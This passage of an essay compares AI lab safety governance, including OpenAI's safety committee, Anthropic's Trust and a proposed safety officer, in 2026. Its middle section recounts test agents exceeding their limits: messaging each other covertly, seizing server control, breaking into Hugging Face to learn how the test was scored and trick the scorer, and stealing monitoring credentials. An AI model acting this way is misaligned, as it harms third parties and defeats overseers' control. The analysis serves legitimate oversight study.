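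Not all the revisions loosen the rules, either. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers. In July, Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold to exclude cases in which AI progress was steady or slowing. Four months later it declared the threshold met, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it rewrites thresholds to avoid reaching them.

The chief executive can't change the policy alone, because the board must approve each version. This protection is still far weaker than that of the Naval Reactors order, which only a new law can change. OpenAI has also revised its framework, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracks.

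Some of Anthropic's most cautious recent steps aren't in the policy. Amodei himself announced the delay to the next model's training, and the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. His accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls the company's voluntary actions first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Until that happens, a later chief executive could drop them without revising the policy.

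### Why the companies leave the decision with executives

Anthropic's main argument is about competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Amodei makes the related argument that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

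OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic also argues that nobody can write the rules in advance. It can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid. In 2024 it stopped having the board approve evaluations beforehand because the most accurate tests changed often. The November threshold supports this argument, since two people could honestly reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

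Both arguments are good reasons for a company to avoid promising too much, but weaker reasons for giving the decision to the chief executive. If judgement has to replace fixed rules, a protected officer could exercise it too, and could also consider what rivals are doing. Who decides matters more when a company relies on judgement, because outsiders can check whether it followed a rule but can't easily check whether it judged well.

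Executives do sometimes choose caution at a cost. In answer to Calvin's criticisms, Amodei listed costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and thezvi accepts that they were costly. But these decisions are evidence only about the people now in charge.

Anthropic seems to see the problem. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. For the most capable models, it recommends that companies have controls strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting around internal rules on the models' use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not firmly promise to adopt it alone.

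## Can a board committee or an independent trust do the job instead?

A board committee can hold stronger legal power over a model than any employee can, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already does. But its members work part-time, have no known staff and rely on the company for most of their information. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead choose most of the directors who oversee the chief executive, and they rarely rule on matters involving a model directly.

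### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they are responsible for protecting charities' assets. OpenAI changed the plan after both pressed it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, though others can too, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

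The committee already existed, but the states' conditions made it harder for OpenAI to weaken. OpenAI agreed to these terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.
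- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, but may observe every meeting of the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee can halt a release even when the thresholds allow it, so a company can't get around the committee by setting thresholds too high for any model to reach. For example, if OpenAI's safety staff found that a model fell short of the High level in the company's Preparedness Framework, the committee could still block its release.

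The scope of the approval right is less clear. The memorandum describes the committee's oversight as covering model "development and deployment", so the right may cover training and internal use as well as release. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the restructuring's critics, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The explicit power to halt applies only to releases.

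The rule about the mission takes investors' losses out of the decision, which should make a delay easier to approve, but it doesn't guarantee caution. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this calls for releasing models widely and soon. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a similar argument from OpenAI's Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed".

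Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. This makes the memorandum much firmer than a safety policy the company can revise five times in six months. But it protects the committee's authority better than it protects the committee's members. It names Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it sets no term for the chair and lists no grounds for removal, so the nonprofit's board could presumably replace him later.

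### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has any effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the transcript quoted by the coalition, he says "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He said that nobody had pushed back.

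Kolter's sworn testimony settles one doubt about the committee, since the company complied both times even though he described these as requests and not orders. He did not say which models they concerned or how long the delays lasted. If the delays were short, the company gave up little by agreeing. Kolter was also describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, so he had a reason to present it as effective. The committee's requests for information may matter more than the two formal requests. Executives who know that giving the committee too little information will delay a release by a week have a reason to test a model properly first.

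The committee faced a bigger decision with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in early September 2026. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, the committee must have cleared it, but neither its decision nor its reasons seem to be on public record.

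That decision would have needed an unusual amount of judgement, because the committee had no written standard to hold OpenAI to. OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, but the framework doesn't specify safeguards for Critical models. The company had promised to update it before any model reached that level and had not done so when it classified Astra. The coalition complained that the company was improvising its protections. A director of Naval Reactors would have written the standard or refused to proceed until it existed.

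The framework also predates the agreements, and it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds allow. An OpenAI employee who checked the framework to see who decides would find the chief executive named, and might not think to take a concern to the committee.

The public has few other ways to check on the committee. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The coalition wanted the first report to explain when the committee had used its powers and what staff it had. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a report, although more than a year has passed since the restructuring. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't yet in breach. But a company keen to show that its committee works would probably have published one by now.

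California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the court may never decide whether the committee did its job.

### Part-time members and a shared board

The committee consists of part-time directors. According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. During the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and called the nonprofit, which has the power to halt a release, a "grantmaking organization". He testified that the company is the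 part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee.

Without its own staff, the committee must rely on the company's employees to tell it what is wrong, and those employees can lose their jobs or their teams. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, most recently the Preparedness team. A company may have good reasons to reorganise safety work, but each time it does, the committee has to work out again whom to ask.

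The overlap between the two boards is a separate problem. As of the scorecard, nine of the 11 people on the nonprofit's board were also directors of the company. If the nonprofit's committee refused a release worth billions, the people most able to replace its members would be directors who also have to consider the company's interest in that money. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told reporters at the time of the restructuring that the committee needed more independence, according to LAist.

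David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are OpenAI customers. The coalition thought this might create conflicts of interest, though it gave no example of either man favouring his own firm.

### Whether Paul Christiano's appointment met the duty

The states anticipated the overlap and required only that, within a year of the restructuring, one director in addition to the chair serve solely on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named that director by early September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

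On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later advised the US government on testing AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards, which would have left the duty unmet.

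Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy both states. Delaware required two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board, and there are now two. California required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read very strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. But even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't claim this and only linked the appointment to its commitments to the two attorneys general.

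Christiano is a good test of whether the committee can be independent, because he doesn't think OpenAI is safe enough. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says that he sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The committee now has two members, Christiano and Kolter, who can read a technical report and argue with the people who wrote it. They are the only directors who don't also sit on the company's board, so any other committee member must sit on both.

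Even Christiano, the committee's most alarmed member, kept his government post when he joined, and promised to recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit above it. It created a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

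The Trust's shares have no economic value and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, and the trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements should "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". A trustee who wants a release delayed therefore doesn't lose money by saying so, unlike nearly everyone who works at the company.

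The prospectus provides for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic recruited another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, for his experience of law and international affairs. These are sensible people to ask whether a company is keeping to its public purpose, but they are less obviously qualified to judge whether test results show that a model is hiding its abilities.

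Anthropic describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The Trust has to approve a safety judgement in only one case, when a Risk Report relies heavily on the danger of other companies' models. Even then, the trustees' refusal would not by itself keep a model off the market.

### The founders' votes

The Trust shares power with Anthropic's seven co-founders. Just before the sale of shares, Anthropic planned to issue a single Class F share to a company the founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. The founders decide by majority how to use it, with one vote each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined.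 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need two other founders to form a majority.

On a straightforward reading, the founders can't stop the Trust from changing most of the board, but they might be able to change the Trust itself. Before the sale of shares, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* called this a failsafe for stockholders, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

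If a similar rule applies now and counts all votes together, removing the Trust would require the founders' votes. Suppose the threshold is 75%. Public shareholders have 49.9% of the votes, so even if they all wanted the company to move faster, they could not remove the Trust by themselves. The founders, who are executives the Trust oversees, could remove it with about half of the public's votes. The real threshold and the way votes are counted may differ.

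Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, The Standard reported. Companies have used that structure to slow hostile takeovers. It would remain after the founders' voting block is gone, when ordinary shareholders would have much more influence over any vote to change the Trust.

Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that independent directors run the nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trustees still have the final say on the majority of seats they control.

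Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator approves it, but he also has a very large company to run. It isn't clear whether the committee can do more than advise the full board. Two states made OpenAI promise to keep its committee, but no one outside Anthropic has made it do the same.

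### Choosing directors and ruling on a model

Suppose Anthropic's trustees learn on Monday that the company will release a model on Friday, and they consider it unsafe. They can tell the chief executive so and advise the board, but they can't order a delay. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either, because they can exercise authority only by choosing directors.

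If the board sided with the chief executive, the trustees would have to remove some of the directors they had chosen and find willing replacements. The new board would then have to meet and order a delay. This could take weeks and would cause a public crisis at a listed company over a single model. Trustees who were 60% sure that the model was unsafe would probably allow its release.

The Trust's power is still useful in slow disagreements, such as whether Anthropic is cutting safety spending year after year. A chief executive who knows that the trustees pick most of his board also has a reason to listen to them early. But that power mainly affects the company's direction and has almost no effect on a release due in a few days. The trustees are somewhat like the two Secretaries above Naval Reactors, who choose the director but don't set the limits for a reactor, except that Anthropic has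 no equivalent of the director.

OpenAI's committee is closer to the Naval Reactors director, in that it can halt one release without removing anyone from their job. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the Trust, because most of the people who choose the company's directors are also on its board.

### Time, staff and information

| | Director of Naval Reactors | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
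|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Full-time, for eight years | Part-time | Receives a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Staff | Headquarters engineers and two laboratories with nearly 8,000 people | None known | Can call for outside reviewers in some cases |
| Technical knowledge | The executive order requires it | At least two AI researchers | A deliberate mix, with AI safety as one part |
| Information | Direct access to anyone who runs a plant | What the company's board receives | Risk Reports and staff criticism of them |
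| Power over one case | Makes the decision | Can halt a release | Approves some Risk Reports |

Of these differences, access to information probably matters most. Kolter receives everything the company regularly gives its own board, plus anything else it gives that board about safety and security. This right covers only what reaches the board, so it excludes a test engineer's worry that never got past a manager. The director of Naval Reactors doesn't depend on managers in this way. Nothing public shows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

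Lack of time also weakens oversight. A part-time member sees a model when the company presents it for review, and by then employees may have used it for months. Naval Reactors works on a reactor from the first drawing, so it can learn of problems while they are still cheap to fix. A committee that first sees a problem the week before launch has to choose between an expensive delay and the risk of launching with the problem.

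OpenAI's committee has enough technical knowledge, at least at the top, but Kolter and Christiano can't personally read the logs of thousands of agents.

### The legal powers of a board

People who prefer a committee to an officer have a strong argument based on the board's legal authority. Under Delaware law, a company's board directs its business, and everyone else's authority, including any veto a safety officer holds, comes from the board. Directors, unlike employees, can dismiss the chief executive. They also owe legal duties to the organisation, and at OpenAI a contract and an agreement with a state back the committee's decisions. An officer would have none of this, even with a senior title and an eight-year employment contract.

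The reply is right about where power comes from but less convincing about whether directors will use it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power and dismissed Sam Altman. The directors had the legal right to do this and gave little explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

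That dispute is an imperfect precedent because it was about Altman's honesty with the board, not the release of a particular model. It does suggest that the power to dismiss a chief executive is hard to use when the staff, and their shares, depend on him. A smaller power, such as delaying a release, may be more useful in practice. Employees who would quit over Altman's dismissal seem to have accepted the delay of two models without protest, if Kolter's account is complete. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's design over Anthropic's, whose trustees would have to act through the directors.

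A company could have both a board committee and a safety officer. The committee could keep the legal power and appoint a full-time officer to use it. The officer would have their own staff and access to the training logs, and only the committee could dismiss the officer. The officer would give the committee information that hadn't passed through the launch team, and an executive who wanted to overrule the officer would have to persuade the committee.

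OpenAI's committee may be able to start on this now. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and access it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Nine of that board's 11 members are also directors of the company.

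## Would such an officer have changed what happened in 2026?

Such an officer might have changed what happened, but only with a say over testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A veto over releases would not have applied, because the harm happened during a test and the model that led the attack was not meant for release. An officer whose agreement was needed before the tests restarted on 7 July would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, if somebody had told the officer what staff saw in May and June.

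Almost everything public about these decisions comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out what happened and when, but doesn't name anyone who made a decision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside review. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied how the agents behaved. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not set out to confirm the company's account.

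### The decisions before the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The company had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither document explains whether this was a decision or an oversight.

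During training runs, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had begun leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. The model that later led the attack was in training at the time.

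On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but responders seem to have discovered this only in July.

The agents were so active that the server crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found signs of administrator control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They closed the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the software's maker, and had a rebuilt server running by 6 July. Some evaluations stopped in the meantime. On 7 July, according to METR, OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments". Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. Neither report identifies who gave the approval.

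According to the technical report's timestamps, agents were back on the internet soon after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening. About 1,200 of them used it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could trick the scorer.

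OpenAI did not decide to end the attack, because it didn't know it was happening. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped early on 12 July, and METR thinks some external process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

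### What each kind of officer might have changed

The table is reasoning about what might have happened, not a finding from either investigation. It assumes a reasonably cautious officer.

| Moment | Officer who can only recommend | Release veto | Concurrence right over testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board | Could have urged a halt to training, if told | No effect | Could have refused new runs, but not stopped existing ones |
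| 27 June: staff advise against stopping | Could have argued the other way | No effect | No effect, unless an alert meant the run needed fresh approval |
| 7 July: tests restart | Could have asked for a longer pause | No effect | Could have kept the tests stopped |
| 11 to 13 July: the attack | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The release veto fails for two separate reasons. The tests came before any release decision, and the model that supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. A veto holder might have held that model back for years without once being asked about it. (The explicit power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model also covers only releases.)

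In principle, late May was the most valuable time to stop. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. In some cases training had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. Halting training in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as delaying the test. But the runs were already under way, so the officer would have needed the right to stop them. The officer would also have had to recognise danger in behaviour OpenAI partly wanted, since it trains agents to cooperate and thinks the improvised messages grew out of that training.

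Even a powerful officer might well have done nothing on 27 June. ExploitGym asks a model to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. An officer who stopped a run at every such alert would soon have stopped all the tests. The on-call staff were in effect already filling the role of an officer who can only make recommendations, and another adviser with the same information would probably have agreed with them.

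A rule might have worked better than an officer here. OpenAI now expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This gives whoever is on call the right to stop the activity. The rule would have changed what happened on 27 June only if that day's alert had counted as one of the most severe, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

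An officer with a concurrence right would have had the best chance of changing events at the restart on 7 July. The tests had already stopped, so refusing would only have delayed them, and no customer was waiting for the results. The repair fixed the flaw the agents had used but did not address why they kept looking for flaws, and they found another way out within about a day. An officer who asked what the agents had been trying to do, and whether anyone had seen it before, might have held the restart for a week or two.

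The officer might also have signed. Staff had found the hole, closed it and rebuilt the server in two days, which looks like a competent response. But an officer who knew about the warnings in late May and on 27 June would have seen this as the third in six weeks, and would have found signing much harder to justify.

An officer could have made the restart conditional on running the reasoning monitors. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. But the monitors already covered most of the work that coding agents did inside OpenAI, so an officer would have had reason to ask, before signing, why they didn't cover these tests too, even without foreseeing the particular flaw.

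### An officer whom nobody tells

The team in May and the responders on 27 June both knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The people repairing the server apparently hadn't heard from either group. An officer briefed by those leaders would have known no more than they did, and so would not have used even an absolute right to stop the tests.

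After the attack, an OpenAI employee conceded that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack. His leaving may have made no difference, but it shows that such a post can be vacant, or about to be, when an attack happens.

An AI safety officer could avoid some of this by questioning the people who run the tests, as the director of Naval Reactors questions reactor operators. An officer who ran the dangerous tests would have received the June alert without waiting for a manager to pass it on. But that officer would also have been responsible for the isolation that failed, and might have been too ready to believe the repair had worked.

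Even a well-informed officer needs a stop order that takes effect quickly. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity inside the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. The company says it is building tools to halt tests across the whole organisation and working out who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

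### When managers stopped without an officer

Ordinary management did stop work in 2026, several times and at some cost. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its models for that reason.

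On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned runs stayed on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "incurred great cost" in adding safeguards. Experts had told the magazine that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

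OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities. The second reason counts in management's favour because it concerned harm that hadn't happened yet. But the paper came out less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so nobody can tell whether executives would have slowed Astra if the attack hadn't happened. Training had continued after the company received warnings during the quieter spring, though those warnings may not have reached executives.

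OpenAI also decided when to start again. On 26 August it wrote that the largest run was still on hold, and two days later it restarted the run. It didn't say in its posts who judged the new safeguards good enough. In September it paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The second pause could mean that OpenAI had restarted too early, or that it had become quicker to stop.

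GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case here where a release veto would have applied, and the company stopped the release without one. A warning from researchers led to a decision, which didn't happen in May. Executives had strong reasons to listen after an expensive and embarrassing summer.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence for relying on executives. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that he was moving pretraining from November to January. He said no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay. WPXI reported that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

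The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a share sale completed less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford to wait. Pressure on the whole industry had also grown since the summer's break-ins, some of them by Anthropic's own models. In his essay, Amodei asks for laws that would block some training until safety catches up, so he doesn't seem to think voluntary delays are enough.

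These cases make it hard to argue that executives always give in to a deadline. They are weaker evidence about how often executives stop when they should, because companies announce their pauses but rarely their decisions to continue. The public knows about the advice of 27 June and the approval of 7 July only because an attack followed. Other tests may have restarted in similar circumstances without causing harm, and other warnings may have led to no action.

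Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she thinks the length of a delay matters less than whether a company takes enough time, voluntarily or not, to meet a reasonable safety standard. But when the delay is voluntary, the company that wants to resume also decides whether it has met the standard. OpenAI has since promised to slow or stop work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", and it would judge for itself which systems those are.

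On 7 July and again on 28 August, work had already paused and someone at OpenAI had to decide whether it was safe to continue. An officer with a concurrence right could take part in such a decision without having to stop anything. Anthropic faces the same decision in January, when it will judge its own progress.

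## Can an officer be independent while holding company shares?

An officer who owns shares in the company can still refuse a launch, but refusing may cost them more than a lifetime's salary. In January Anthropic will decide whether to begin the training run it postponed. If a co-founder is Responsible Scaling Officer then, every 1% move in the share price will change that person's wealth by about $250 million. A hired officer would have a much smaller stake, but could lose most of it along with the job.

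### How pay and career affect judgement

A financial interest can affect even an honest officer's judgment. In an experiment published in 1993, George Loewenstein and colleagues had students read the papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, take one side, and guess what the judge had awarded. Although accurate guesses earned a bonus, students on the plaintiff's side guessed about $14,500 more than those on the defendant's side. In a follow-up, 28% of pairs who knew their sides before reading failed to agree a settlement, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their sides afterward. Having an interest in the answer seems to change how people read the evidence, and an officer with shares already knows which conclusion pays better when reading a model's test results.

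Unvested grants, which promise shares to an employee only if they stay for a set time, add a different pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its finance chief, Krishna Rao, 1,862,140 stock units that depend on his continued employment, according to Financial Express. At the closing price on 30 November they were worth about $198 million. A safety officer would probably get less than a finance chief, but would also have to risk the next instalment to argue with the boss.

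Stock units held by Rao and chief executive Dario Amodei could vest only once the registration of Anthropic's share sale took effect. An officer on the same terms would have had a strong reason to avoid a public dispute over safety in October 2026, a month before the sale.

Cash bonuses matter less than shares, at least at Anthropic. According to Financial Express, Amodei's 2025 package of $17.96 million consisted of $654,167 in salary, $13.29 million in stock units and options, and $4.01 million in other benefits, mostly personal security and a share buyback. It included no annual bonus. A bonus tied to a launch date would create the same conflict of interest more directly, but it would be easier to remove.

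An officer's promotion may also depend on the people the officer checks. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Sam McCandlish reported to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, in November 2025. McCandlish may now be the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and Amodei runs its core operations.

Only a few companies build frontier models, so an officer who blocks launches may worry about finding another job. This fear may be exaggerated, since Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. But Leike was a well-known researcher, and a rival gained from hiring him. An officer who stopped a release and could never discuss why would have less to show a new employer.

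### What a founder's stake is worth

Anthropic's amended prospectus listed 242,351,170 shares for Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as of 30 September 2026. He sold 3,378,378 shares in the November offering and kept 238,972,792, according to Financial Express. At the 30 November close of $106.45, his remaining shares were worth about $25.4 billion, so a 1% price move changes his wealth by about $254 million.

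The count includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units, which together make up just over 1% of the total. Exercising the options probably costs very little compared with the share price. US disclosure rules count only awards due within 60 days, so the total excludes any stock units that vest later. Nearly all of his wealth in the company is therefore in shares he would keep if he lost his job.

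Kaplan may have handed the post of Responsible Scaling Officer back to McCandlish. A November 2026 profile in Expansión described Kaplan as responsible for evaluating models and reducing risk but didn't use the title. A change of officer would hardly affect this calculation, because the two men's holdings differ by less than 1%.

| Person | Role | Holding or pay | Value at $106.45 | Effect of a 1% move |
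|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024, perhaps still | 238,972,792 shares | $25.4 billion | $254 million |
| Sam McCandlish | Possibly the present officer | 240,005,472 shares | $25.5 billion | $255 million |
| Vas Narasimhan | Board's safety and risk committee | 176,050 shares | $18.7 million | $187,000 |
| Chris Liddell | Board's safety and risk committee | 9,410 stock units | $1 million | $10,000 |
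| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fixed annual fee | None | None |
| William Houston | Director of Naval Reactors | Admiral's pay | None | None |

(Liddell had also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the offering, which the table leaves out.)

A four-star admiral's basic pay is capped at a little under $230,000 a year, plus allowances for housing and food. A 1% move in Anthropic's share price is worth more to Kaplan than a thousand years of that salary. Houston is paid the same whether a submarine sails on time or stays in port, and a superior can't take away his earned pension over a technical disagreement. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, with exceptions for small holdings. If Houston owned a large stake in a shipbuilder, he would have to sell it or stay out of decisions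 about that company.

Anthropic applies a similar rule to outside reviewers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, organisations that review its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and neither may the individual reviewers or their superiors. Those individuals also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy sets no such conditions for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the same reports. Kaplan once shared a house with Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, which cited the New York Times. The rules for reviewers would allow a former housemate but exclude a shareholder.

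The difference has a reasonable explanation. The company wants the reviewer to bring an outside view and the officer to know the models from the inside, and nearly everyone who knows them that well holds shares.

### Does a fortune make an officer harder to pressure?

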